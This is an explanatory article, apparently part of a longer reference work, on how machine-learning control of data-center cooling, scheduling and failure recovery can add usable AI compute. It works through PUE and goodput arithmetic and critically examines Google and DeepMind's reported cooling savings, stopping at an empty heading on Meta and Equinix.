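# AI optimization of data-center operations as a source of additional AI compute

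## What a computing fleet is and where its capacity is lost

AI optimization of data-center operations means using machine-learning systems to run a data center's buildings and machines. These systems control cooling pumps and fans, assign jobs to machines, allocate electrical power and keep long training runs going when hardware fails. No data center uses all of its computing capacity for finished work, so an operator that recovers part of the loss gets more computing from machines it already owns.

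A company's *fleet* is all the machines it operates across its data centers, treated as one pool of capacity. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2025) treats an entire data center as one massive machine, and the idea of a fleet extends this to all of a company's sites. Small gains are worth pursuing at this scale because getting 1% more out of each of 500,000 servers is equivalent to adding 5,000 servers.

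### Two pools of machines

A large AI company owns two different kinds of machine, so describing its fleet as "one pool" is a simplification. General-purpose servers consist mainly of ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory, and they run search, email, databases and most other software. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). Large models train on accelerators. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes the TPU fleet that Google uses for its internal work, in which CPUs still host the accelerators, schedule jobs and prepare data.

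Capacity does not move freely between CPU servers and accelerators such as TPUs. A CPU can in principle do the same arithmetic as a TPU, but far too slowly to be useful for training a large model. An ordinary job also takes only a slice of a server, say four processor cores and some memory, while a large training job takes thousands of whole chips connected in a particular layout. Operators further divide each kind of hardware into separate pools. Google's cloud business, for instance, keeps separate groups of servers for different families of virtual machine (a slice of a real computer that behaves like a whole one), as Ling, Worah and colleagues describe in *LAVA* (2024).

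So a company that recovers 1% of its general-purpose capacity does not gain 1% more capacity for training. Extra CPU capacity does help training when accelerators sit idle waiting for CPUs to load and transform data. But only some jobs have this bottleneck, and the percentage recovered in general-purpose capacity is a poor guide to the gain in training capacity.

### From the grid connection to the chip

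Electricity typically enters a large data center at 13.8 kilovolts and reaches the processor at about one volt. *EasyRider* (2026) describes the usual route: an on-site substation, switchgear, uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs, which carry the load through an outage), distribution units, and then the racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. Every conversion turns some of the energy into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators on the circuit board. Cooling uses more energy, since nearly all the electricity the machines draw becomes heat that must be removed from the building.

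The standard measure of this overhead is *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, which the industry body The Green Grid introduced in 2007:

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The *PUE overhead* is the part above 1.0, so a site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 0.2 units of energy on cooling, electrical losses and other overhead for every unit that reaches the computing equipment. That is 20% of the computing energy but 16.7% of the 1.2-unit total. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and people who report cooling savings do not always say which base they are using.

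PUE varies widely between sites. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. Most of the fall came before 2014, when operators made the cheap improvements, including better cooling controls. The average counts a small old site as heavily as a huge new one. Weighting sites by size lowers it to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports a fleet-wide PUE of 1.09 for 2025. The average surveyed site therefore has nearly six times as much overhead per unit of computing energy as Google's fleet, which leaves more room for improvements in cooling.

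At a PUE of 1.09, about 92 of every 100 kilowatt-hours drawn from the grid reach the computing equipment. If the meter is at the input to the rack, more energy is lost after it, in the rack's power supply and the voltage regulators. With losses at the middle of the ranges above, about 78 kilowatt-hours reach the chips and the components around them. At a PUE of 1.52, about 56 do. PUE does not capture the losses after the meter.

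PUE also doesn't measure whether servers are doing useful work. It counts the power used by idle servers as computing power, and *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (Sliwko, 2025) puts an idle machine's power draw at around half its peak. A data center full of idle servers could therefore have an excellent PUE. PUE changes with the weather too. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists a PUE of 1.09 for its site in Storey County, Nevada, in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third. If an operator switched on a new cooling controller in August and judged it in January, it would look effective whether or not it helped. An *A/B test* avoids this problem by applying the change to one part of a system and comparing that part with an unchanged part over the same period.

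Electricity saved on cooling becomes compute only if the operator can feed it to more chips or let the existing ones draw more, which depends partly on the wiring. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site where each main switchboard has a planning budget of 2.7 megawatts for computing and 0.3 for mechanical systems, and where the panels that feed the racks carry at most 197.5 kilowatts each. Racks of current accelerators draw more than 100 kilowatts. A panel can feed one 110-kilowatt rack but not two, and the remaining 87.5 kilowatts go to waste unless a smaller rack can use them. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) study such stranded power in *Designing Datacenter Power Delivery Hierarchies for the AI Era*, using production data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They conclude that planners should aim for the capacity they can deploy over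 the years, since installed megawatts overstate it.

### Machines left partly empty

A *cluster scheduler* decides which machine runs which job. (An operating system also has a scheduler, but it divides processor time within a single machine.) Google's cluster scheduler is called Borg. For each job, Borg rules out every machine that lacks room or fails a hard requirement, then scores the rest and picks the one with the best score. The score reflects several aims, such as packing jobs tightly and spreading a service over machines that are unlikely to fail together.

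Packing jobs tightly is a form of *bin packing*, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. No known method always finds the best answer to large cases in reasonable time, and a scheduler has to decide at once, before it knows what jobs will come next. So it relies on a *heuristic*, a simple rule that gives good decisions quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents one such rule for Borg. Google DeepMind's coding agent, also called AlphaEvolve, wrote the rule, which is based only on processor and memory.

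Bad packing leaves *stranded resources*, free capacity that no job can use because the machine has run out of something else. Suppose a server has 64 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, and its jobs have taken all the cores and 384 gigabytes. The other 128 gigabytes, 25% of the memory, are stranded until a job ends. The blog Computer Architecture Today mentions cloud providers that found up to 25% of memory stranded when customers had rented every core.

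To measure stranding, Google takes a representative mix of virtual machines and simulates adding them to the fleet until no more fit. The capacity still free at that point is stranded. Google also tracks how many servers are completely empty, because the largest jobs need a whole one. Ten servers that are each 90% full have as much free space between them as one empty server, but a job that needs a whole server can use only the empty one. Ling and colleagues estimate that a lasting improvement of one percentage point on either measure can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. The simulation describes a full cluster, though. When demand is low and half the machines have room, better packing does not get more work done that day, although it may let the operator put some machines into a low-power state.

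### Jobs that wait and work that disappears

A training job that asks for 4,096 accelerator chips cannot start with 4,095, and it usually needs them connected in a certain shape. A fleet may therefore have enough free chips but be unable to start the job because they are in different clusters. The scheduler can make room by evicting smaller jobs, which sets those jobs back. Operators also leave some machines underused on purpose so that urgent work can start promptly, and better software would not necessarily remove that part of the loss.

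The older measure of how well a scheduler does is occupancy, the share of chips allocated to some job. Occupancy overstates performance because it counts chips held by jobs that can't start yet. If a job needs 4,096 chips and holds 4,095 of them for an hour while waiting for the last one, occupancy is nearly perfect but the job has done nothing. Wongpanich and colleagues replace occupancy with *scheduling goodput*, the share of the fleet's chip-time (chips multiplied by hours) in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. For Google's TPU fleet, they report values above 95% at every job size.

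A training job that has all its chips still spends time starting and connecting them, loading and compiling the program, and reading in data. It also loses time to failures. A long run periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's state from which it can resume. When a chip breaks, the run returns to the latest checkpoint and loses all the work done since. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. If a run of that size saved a checkpoint once an hour, a failure 50 minutes after a save would waste more than 13,000 chip-hours, even though every chip had been busy the whole time. *Runtime goodput* is the share of a job's allocated time spent on progress that a checkpoint preserves, so it reflects both kinds of loss.

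The last loss occurs within the program. Even when a job is making progress, its chips may be fetching numbers from memory or exchanging results instead of calculating. *Program goodput* is the time the job would take at the chip's theoretical peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes. Google estimates the ideal time from the model's mathematical operations before the compiler (the software that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip) rearranges them, so that a compiler can't score well by adding needless operations and running them fast.

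### The goodput identity and the operational boundary

Google's engineers multiply the three shares together:

fleet productivity = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

The first factor is allocated chip-time divided by the fleet's total chip-time. The second, runtime goodput, is saved, productive chip-time divided by allocated chip-time. Multiplying the two gives the share of all chip-time that produced saved progress. The third, program goodput, measures how close the programs came to full speed. With invented values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the fleet delivers about 43% of its theoretical output. Because the factors are multiplied, the same proportional gain in any of them raises output equally. Cutting restart losses until runtime goodput rises from 0.90 to 0.945 adds 5% to output, as does raising program goodput from 0.50 to 0.525.

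Raising one factor can lower another. Suppose a better compiler shortens the computation in each training step, but the accelerators were already waiting for CPUs to supply data. Program goodput rises, runtime goodput falls, and the fleet produces the same amount as before. Reducing the time lost to restarts lowers scheduling goodput, but total output still rises. A published improvement in a single factor therefore doesn't show that the fleet does more work.

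The identity excludes facility overhead and losses on general-purpose servers. It starts from chips that already have power, while facility overhead affects how many chips a site can run. It also covers only accelerators. Stranded memory on a general-purpose server is a similar kind of loss to low scheduling goodput, but it belongs to the general-purpose pool and needs its own measurement.

The identity gives a workable boundary between running a data center better and writing faster programs. Operational gains reduce facility overhead or raise scheduling and runtime goodput without changing each job's arithmetic. Faster programs raise program goodput. For example, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel (a small program for one operation on the chip) by 23% on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

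Whether a gain counts as operational depends on the kind of loss it reduces, regardless of who or what reduces it. AlphaEvolve has been used on both operational losses and other kinds. Some cases are awkward to classify. For example, time spent compiling a program counts against runtime goodput, so compiling on cheap CPUs before the accelerators start is an operational gain, even though it looks like compiler engineering.

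### Two meanings of effective compute

For a data-center operator, *effective compute* is the useful AI work a fleet delivers, as distinct from its rated capacity. Forecasters of AI progress use the same term for physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a claim that AI has increased effective compute can mean either. A training method that reaches the same model quality with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute in the forecasters' sense, even though the fleet performs no more operations than before. A better scheduler or cooling controller does not change algorithmic efficiency. It increases effective compute in the forecasters' sense only if they measure physical compute by the operations a fleet actually performs, rather than by the chips installed.

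## How much operational improvement could add, by calculation

A site's useful output follows from a two-step calculation. The first step gives the number of chips that can run at once:

chips running = the smaller of *chips installed* and *site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)*

Site power is the most electricity the site can draw. Dividing it by PUE gives the power that reaches the computing equipment, and dividing that by the power per chip gives the number of chips the site can run. The power per chip has to include the chip's share of everything else in the racks, such as host processors, memory and network switches.

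Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing, multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to estimate the total facility power needed to run it. It takes the multiplier from a data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers. The multiplier includes cooling and electrical losses, so the result replaces the product of PUE and power per chip. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 2,500 watts of site power, and a 100-megawatt site could run 40,000 of them.

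The second step turns running chips into finished work:

useful output = chips running × chip speed × scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Chip speed is the theoretical peak, and the three goodputs are the shares defined in the previous section.

### Power-limited and chip-limited sites

A site is *power-limited* if it has, or could get, more chips than it can power, and *chip-limited* if it has power to spare. A lower PUE lets more chips run at a power-limited site but only lowers the electricity bill at a chip-limited one. Better scheduling and fewer restarts raise output at both.

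Operators try to buy chips and power in matching amounts, so the two limits are often close. Suppose the 100-megawatt site owns 40,200 chips, 200 more than it can power, and better cooling frees enough electricity for 650 chips. The operator can switch on the 200 idle chips immediately, but the rest of the freed power adds no computing until more chips arrive. The power also has to reach a rack, and some electrical panels have no room to connect another rack.

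A power limit applies at every moment, whereas published PUEs are averages over a quarter or a year. Google reported a summer PUE of 1.22 for its Nevada site in 2025, at which a 100-megawatt supply would leave 82 megawatts for computing. At the site's winter PUE of 1.09, the same supply would leave 92 megawatts. An operator that installed enough chips to use all 92 would have to idle or slow some of them in summer. A cooling controller that saves energy only in mild weather can therefore improve the annual PUE without increasing the number of chips the site can run at full speed all year.

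### A worked example

The inputs here do not describe any actual fleet. A power-limited site starts with a PUE of 1.12, scheduling goodput of 95% and runtime goodput of 90%. A new cooling controller cuts the PUE overhead by 15%, the reduction DeepMind reported at Google in 2016. The overhead falls from 0.12 to 0.102, and PUE to 1.102. Better job placement raises scheduling goodput to 96%, and faster recovery from failures raises runtime goodput to 92%. Chip speed and program goodput stay the same.

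- Power for computing: 1.12 ÷ 1.102 = 1.016, a gain of 1.6%
- Scheduling: 0.96 ÷ 0.95 = 1.011, a gain of 1.1%
- Runtime: 0.92 ÷ 0.90 = 1.022, a gain of 2.2%
- Combined: 1.12/1.102 × 0.96/0.95 × 0.92/0.90 = 1.050, a gain of about 5.0%

The 15% cut in overhead adds less compute than the two extra percentage points of runtime goodput, because overhead was already small.

For the site with 40,000 running chips, a 5.0% gain is equivalent to adding about 2,000 chips. About 650 of those are physical chips that the operator has to buy or take out of storage. The other 1,350 or so come from better use of the chips already running.

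If the site is chip-limited, the cooling term drops out and the gain is 3.3%. The controller still saves about 1.6% of the electricity, but this doesn't add compute. At a site drawing 100 megawatts all year, the saving is about 14,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $1 million at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

The calculation also assumes that another job is always waiting. Jobs that lose less time to restarts finish sooner, and without a queue the chips they release would sit idle, so scheduling goodput would fall. The assumption looks safe for the large cloud companies in 2026. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet the year's demand. By November, the large committed capacity of its cloud business, AWS, was mostly sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS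 Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Customers also described trouble getting ordinary virtual machines on demand, so capacity recovered on general-purpose servers would probably be used too.

### The ceilings

Facility improvements can add at most the PUE overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, reaching a perfect 1.0 would give 10% more power for computing, and no cooling controller can add more than that. Improving scheduling from 95% to 100% would add 5.3% (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053), and improving runtime goodput from 90% to 100% would add 11.1%.

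For the site in the worked example, perfecting all three would multiply output by 1.12 ÷ (0.95 × 0.90) = 1.31, a gain of 31%. The improvements in the example capture about a sixth of that gain. Faster programs could add more. If program goodput starts at 50%, raising it to 100% would double output.

Operators will not reach these ceilings, because removing heat from a building takes energy, jobs take time to start, and some machines are kept free for urgent work. Cooling software also doesn't affect electrical losses. According to Mughees and colleagues, power distribution and backup power supplies typically lose 4–7% of the electricity. If Google's equipment were typical, those losses would make up roughly half or more of its fleet's overhead, and a cooling controller could reduce only the remaining few percentage points.

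Wongpanich and colleagues note that Google could tune its scheduler to favor medium-sized jobs, which it evicts more readily than very large ones, but that this could lower scheduling goodput for other jobs.

### How the ceiling varies between operators

The facility ceiling depends heavily on who operates the site. Among Google's campuses with a full year of data, PUE ranges from 1.04 in Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 in Storey County, Nevada. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, respondents' largest sites averaged 1.45, and almost a quarter of respondents worked at a site below 1.3. The table applies the same 15% cut in overhead to these figures and to the averages given earlier.

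| Site or group | PUE | Ceiling with perfect facilities | Gain from a 15% cut in overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Lancaster, Ohio | 1.04 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Google, whole fleet | 1.09 | 9% | 1.3% |
| Google, Storey County, Nevada | 1.15 | 15% | 2.0% |
| Uptime Institute, average weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 36% | 4.1% |
| Donnellan and colleagues, respondents' largest sites | 1.45 | 45% | 4.9% |
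| Donnellan and colleagues, average site | 1.52 | 52% | 5.4% |

The gains in the last column are extra power for computing, which becomes extra computing only at a power-limited site.

A forecast by the research firm Gartner (2026) provides a rough check on the industry figures. Gartner expects data centers worldwide to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, including 370 for servers. If servers were the whole computing load, the worldwide PUE would be about 1.53. Gartner groups all other use under "cooling and other infrastructure". If that category includes storage and network equipment, which PUE counts as computing, the true figure is lower and may be closer to Uptime Institute's weighted 1.36.

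An ordinary site can't close most of its gap with software. Donnellan and colleagues say the slow progress of recent years has come largely from new buildings, because major upgrades to old ones are costly and may interrupt service. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, an Amazon-funded analysis of the top twenty operators, found that companies running their own purpose-built infrastructure tend to have lower PUEs. These companies can choose servers that tolerate warmer air and design the cooling around them, whereas a landlord has to cool whatever servers its tenants bring.

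The sites where operational improvement could add the most compute are poor places to train large models. In the Uptime survey, 76% of respondents had no rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more, while a rack of current accelerators can draw over 100 kilowatts. A 5.4% gain at an average site is therefore a poor guide to the gain in training capacity. For the companies with the most efficient buildings, the gain is closer to 1%.

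### Why the gains shrink, and what reopens them

Repeating an improvement yields less each time when the total possible gain is fixed. If engineers at the site with a PUE of 1.12 repeatedly cut the remaining overhead by 15%, the first cut would free 1.6% more power for computing, the second 1.4%, the third 1.2% and the tenth 0.4%. All ten together would add 9.4%. Compounding the first gain ten times would give more than 17%, which is impossible because eliminating all the overhead would add only 12%.

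In practice, later cuts are also harder, because engineers tend to find the easy ones first. The same arithmetic applies to scheduling and runtime goodput, since neither can exceed 100%.

However, new buildings can make the starting point worse again. London and Mesa, Arizona, first appear in Google's 2026 figures, with quarterly PUEs of 1.26 and 1.22. Some earlier sites also began high but improved, such as Papillion, Nebraska, whose quarterly PUE fell from 1.18 at the start of 2022 to 1.07 in the 2026 figures. Not every new site starts high, though. Red Oak, Texas, another newcomer, had a PUE of 1.10 in its first reported quarter.

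New workloads have a similar effect on goodput. Wongpanich and colleagues describe a case in bulk inference, which runs trained models over large batches of stored inputs. These jobs had mostly used models small enough to fit on one chip. As models grew, engineers had to split them across several chips, which slowed data reading, and in some newer designs machines had to wait for one another. Runtime goodput for this part of the fleet fell for several months. Over one year, the share of the fleet's jobs that needed the largest numbers of chips also rose, and those jobs are harder to place.

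There is therefore always something for operations software to improve, but much of its work restores efficiency recently lost to growth. If a fleet's runtime goodput falls from 92% to 88% after a change of models and then returns to 92%, its operator can report a 4.5% improvement even though the fleet is no more efficient than it was before the change.

New hardware also changes terms in the formula that have no such ceiling. At a power-limited site, output depends on how much arithmetic a chip does per watt, which improves by roughly 40% a year for AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Fleets are also growing quickly. Google's data centers used 38.4% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

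### Which limit binds in 2026

Whether better cooling adds computing capacity depends on what operators are short of, and published accounts of the shortage have changed. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a company limited by power. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he said his problem was a lack of "warm shells" to plug chips into, not the supply of chips. These shells are empty data-center buildings that already have power and other infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, so he was short of buildings as well as electricity.

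Most of the reports from 2026 point to chips instead:

- In January C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, relayed a message from cloud providers: they had planned their power years ago, and TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes the exchange.
- In March Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, argued that the industry had moved from shortages of packaging and power to a shortage of chip and memory production.
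- In July Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported that AI chipmakers still faced shortages, with both advanced production and packaging tight.
- In December Wei was still telling customers that TSMC had no extra wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Shilov (2026), in *Remember his face*, traces the shortage to a lack of chipmaking tools.

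Gartner took the opposite view in June, stating that power availability now constrains AI capacity. *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race* (Davison, 2026) reports that GlobalData analysts see demand exceeding supply for chips, memory and power alike.

A count of chips standing idle for lack of electricity would settle the matter, but none of these sources provides one. Wei sells chips and was repeating what customers had told him. Gartner forecasts electricity use but doesn't compare it with chip supply. Chiam and colleagues give the most detailed case. They model TSMC's N3 process, which the main AI accelerators are moving to, and expect its production lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has no finished factory space for more lines, so they expect it to fall short of demand for two years. On balance, the evidence suggests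 that chips are the main limit for the largest buyers in 2026, though some sites are still short of power.

The limiting input may well change again, because some inputs take longer to expand than others. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy GPUs in bulk, one to two years to build a data center, and two to three years to build a very large one or a power plant. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Companies that responded to the 2025 power shortage by ordering buildings and generators could end up short of chips, then short of power again once new chip factories open.

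Smaller operators may not face either shortage. Donnellan and colleagues found that most respondents have enough power for their near-term plans, so cooling software would mainly save them money.

For a large AI company that can't get more chips, the 3.3% version of the worked example is the better guide. All of that gain comes from scheduling and runtime. These improvements are worth more during a chip shortage because the company can't buy the equivalent 1,300 chips.

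## Operators' reports on AI-controlled cooling

The 15% cut in overhead used in the worked example comes from a test at one Google data center in 2016. By then, Google had been applying machine learning to its cooling plants for about two years. Its engineers first built a model that predicted a site's PUE, then built a system that advised the site's operators, and later let the software control the equipment directly.

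### Predicting PUE

A large cooling plant combines pumps, fans, chillers (refrigeration machines) and cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. Changing one setting alters the work the other machines have to do, so standard engineering formulas predict the plant's efficiency poorly. Operators can't try every combination of settings on a live site. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (2014), Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-center team, trained a neural network to predict the plant's efficiency. According to Joe Kava, in *Better data centers through machine learning*, the work began as a "20 percent project", Google's name for a project that employees pursue outside their official jobs.

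The network took 19 inputs, including the servers' power draw, the number of pumps, chillers and towers running, their temperature settings and the weather. Gao trained and tested it on 184,435 readings taken at five-minute intervals over about two years. Its average error on the test readings was 0.004, which is 0.4% of a PUE of 1.10 and 4% of the 0.10 that represents overhead. Gao shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test readings were taken within minutes of a training reading. The model would probably do worse in weather unlike any in its training data.

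Gao estimated how much each input affected PUE by varying it while holding the others fixed. The heat and moisture in the outside air had the largest effect, followed closely by the servers' power draw. PUE also fell when the cooling load was spread across more towers, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, using roughly a quarter of the power.

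The savings Gao confirmed on real equipment were small. The model predicted that making the cooling water 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran a site that way for three weeks, and Gao compared the result with 18 months at the old temperature, using only periods with similar weather and server load. PUE was about 0.005 lower when only the cooling towers ran, but not in summer conditions, when the chillers also ran. When electrical work required moving about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere, Google used simulations and the local team's experience to find settings that lowered PUE by about 0.02 from the previous configuration.

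### Advising the operators

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, joined the work in 2016. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three ensembles, groups of neural networks whose predictions the system combined. One ensemble predicted average future PUE, which the system used to find settings that should save energy. The other two predicted how those settings would affect the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system didn't recommend any that would break the site's operating limits. Human operators checked the recommendations and carried them out.

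DeepMind tested the system on a live data center by turning its recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao's graph of what they call a typical day shows PUE dropping sharply when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. They report a 40% reduction in cooling energy, a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, and the lowest PUE the site had ever recorded.

The two percentages fit together if cooling made up 37.5% of the overhead, since 40% of 37.5% is 15%. The rest was electrical losses and other uses that a cooling controller can't reduce. Google counts a good deal under "other": since 2013 its overhead has included substations, water treatment, offices and even employee cafeterias and gyms. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the calculation runs as follows:

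- Before: 0.045 for cooling + 0.075 for everything else = 0.120
- After: 0.027 for cooling + 0.075 for everything else = 0.102

This is the drop that freed 1.6% more power for computing in the worked example.

Later writers have often misreported the 15% cut in PUE overhead as a cut in PUE itself. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits Google with a 15% improvement in overall PUE and says the system covered its global fleet. But Google's fleet PUE in 2016 was 1.12, and 15% less than that is 0.95, which is impossible because a PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. Chauhan's *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* gives a possible result, with PUE falling from about 1.45 to about 1.25 at one Google site. However, no site in Google's 2016 figures had an annual PUE above 1.24, and a 15% cut in overhead would only bring 1.45 down to 1.38. Anyone who estimates extra compute from a 15%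 cut in PUE would conclude that it frees nearly 18% more power for computing, about eleven times the real figure.

### Letting the software act

Operators told DeepMind that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a successor that sets the equipment itself. It repeats the same loop every five minutes:

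1. The system, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system picks the actions that should use the least energy without breaking its safety limits.
4. The data center's own control system checks those actions against its local limits and then carries them out.

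DeepMind built eight safety mechanisms around the loop. Two of them screen actions in advance:

- **Uncertainty estimates.** The system calculates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Two-layer verification.** The cloud software checks each action against limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system checks it again.

The other six deal with faults and with handing back control:

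- **Continuous monitoring.** The system watches for violations of the safety limits while it is in control.
- **Automatic failover.** If a violation occurs, the plant goes to a neutral state.
- **Smooth transfer.** The handover avoids sudden changes to the equipment.
- **Constant communication.** The cloud software and the plant stay in continuous contact.
- **Backup rules.** Conventional rules and heuristics take over when the AI is off.
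- **Human override.** Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence.

The uncertainty estimates address a weakness Gao had noted in 2014, that the model may be less accurate in conditions with little data. Without them, an optimizer could choose a setting just because the model was wrong about it. The local check doesn't depend on the neural networks being right. DeepMind also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the plant could use, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gives up some energy savings for safety.

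Gamble and Gao report that the plants' improvement over their historical performance before AI control grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The improvement is measured in kilowatts per ton, the electricity needed for each unit of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed). They attribute the growth to additional training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period.

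The rise in Gamble and Gao's graph may have another explanation. The graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, but the system had been in place for only months. If the early points averaged in months before direct control, the line would have risen as those months dropped out, even if the software never improved. Gamble and Gao also don't explain the shaded band around the line, so readers can't tell whether it is an error range.

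The 30% and the 40% from 2016 use different measures, so the lower figure doesn't show that performance declined. Kilowatts per ton measures the power a plant uses per unit of cooling, regardless of whether the building needed that much cooling. If the amount of cooling stayed the same and cooling was again 37.5% of overhead, a 30% improvement would cut overhead by about 11%. PUE would fall from 1.12 to about 1.107, making 1.2% more power available for computing.

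### What the comparisons leave out

Before-and-after comparisons of PUE can mislead. Gao's 2014 analysis found that the two largest influences on PUE were the weather and the servers' load, and the cooling controller can't change either. Google's fleet PUE was 1.11 in the first quarter of 2016 and 1.14 in the third. That seasonal difference of 0.03 is larger than the 0.018 reduction that a 15% cut in overhead would produce at a PUE of 1.12.

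Load can affect PUE even more. Google reported a quarterly PUE of 1.26 at one site in 2014 and explained that the site was not yet carrying its full computing load. Cooling plants run inefficiently when they are mostly idle, so the PUE of a new site tends to improve as servers arrive. A controller installed during that period can appear to have caused the improvement even if it had no effect.

Turning a system on and off within a day, as DeepMind did in 2016, removes most of the seasonal problem but not the effect of the daily cycle of temperature and load. Buildings and cooling water also store heat. If the software saves energy partly by letting them warm up, the conventional controls have to remove some of that heat when the test ends, which makes the "off" period look less efficient than it is. Alternating whole days or weeks would reduce this effect, and several repetitions would give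 an error range. Evans and Gao give no error range and don't say how many days the test lasted.

Evans and Gao don't name the test site. In the second quarter of 2016, the annual PUE of Google's campuses ranged from 1.09 in Belgium to 1.21 in Singapore. A 15% cut in overhead would have lowered PUE by about 0.014 in Belgium and 0.032 in Singapore, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage at both. Evans and Gao describe the saving across Google's data centers as "up to" 40%, which suggests that the test site was among the better cases.

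### Google's fleet PUE

If AI control had substantially cut overhead across Google's fleet, the fleet's published PUE should have fallen. The table gives that PUE for the twelve months ending each December.

| Year | Fleet PUE | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.20 | Google begins publishing PUE |
| 2009 | 1.19 | |
| 2010 | 1.16 | |
| 2011 | 1.14 | Google adds natural gas and office electricity to overhead |
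| 2012 | 1.12 | |
| 2013 | 1.12 | Google adds substations and other buildings to overhead |
| 2014 | 1.12 | Gao publishes the PUE model |
| 2015 | 1.12 | |
| 2016 | 1.12 | DeepMind tests the advisory system |
| 2017 | 1.11 | DeepMind's graph of direct control begins in September |
| 2018 | 1.11 | DeepMind announces direct control |
| 2019 | 1.10 | |
| 2020–2023 | 1.10 | |
| 2024–2025 | 1.09 | |

Most of the reduction in Google's overhead came before this software existed. Overhead fell by 40% between 2008 and 2012, even though Google began counting more things as overhead in 2011. It fell by another 25% over the next twelve years. In its notes on the early period, Google credits better operating practice, fuller sites and new cooling equipment. At two data centers, cooling retrofits helped lower quarterly PUEs from 1.22 and 1.19 to 1.14 within a year, a bigger change than the 2016 test implies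 for a typical Google site.

The annual figure then stayed at 1.12 for five years and fell to 1.11 at the end of 2017. The decline had already begun when direct control started, at about that time. PUEs for the second and third quarters of 2017 were each 0.01 lower than a year before. The advisory system may have contributed to these earlier drops, as may changes unrelated to AI.

If Google had achieved the 2016 result everywhere, its fleet PUE would have fallen from 1.12 to about 1.10, a level it reached at the end of 2019. The 2018 result would have lowered it to about 1.11, the figure for that year. The published figures are therefore compatible with both claims, but also with AI control having done very little, because the expected change is barely larger than the rounding. With two decimal places, a reported fall from 1.12 to 1.11 could reflect an actual change of anywhere from almost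 zero to almost 0.02.

The mix of sites also changed as new campuses opened with high PUEs and then improved. One campus in the Netherlands went from a PUE of 1.22 in its first reported quarter to 1.10 in the next.

If AI control caused the whole decline in the series, from a PUE of 1.12 to 1.09, it freed about 2.8% more power for computing over nearly a decade. Its contribution could be larger only if it also offset something that would have raised PUE, such as expansion into hotter places.

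Google could settle much of this by publishing the date each campus switched to AI control. Singapore's annual PUE, for instance, fell from 1.20 at the end of 2016 to 1.15 at the end of 2019, in a climate that varies little over the year. With the switching dates, outsiders could check whether each campus's PUE fell when it switched, and compare it with campuses that had not yet switched. Gamble and Gao say only that the system was running in "multiple" data centers.

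### Meta and Equinix

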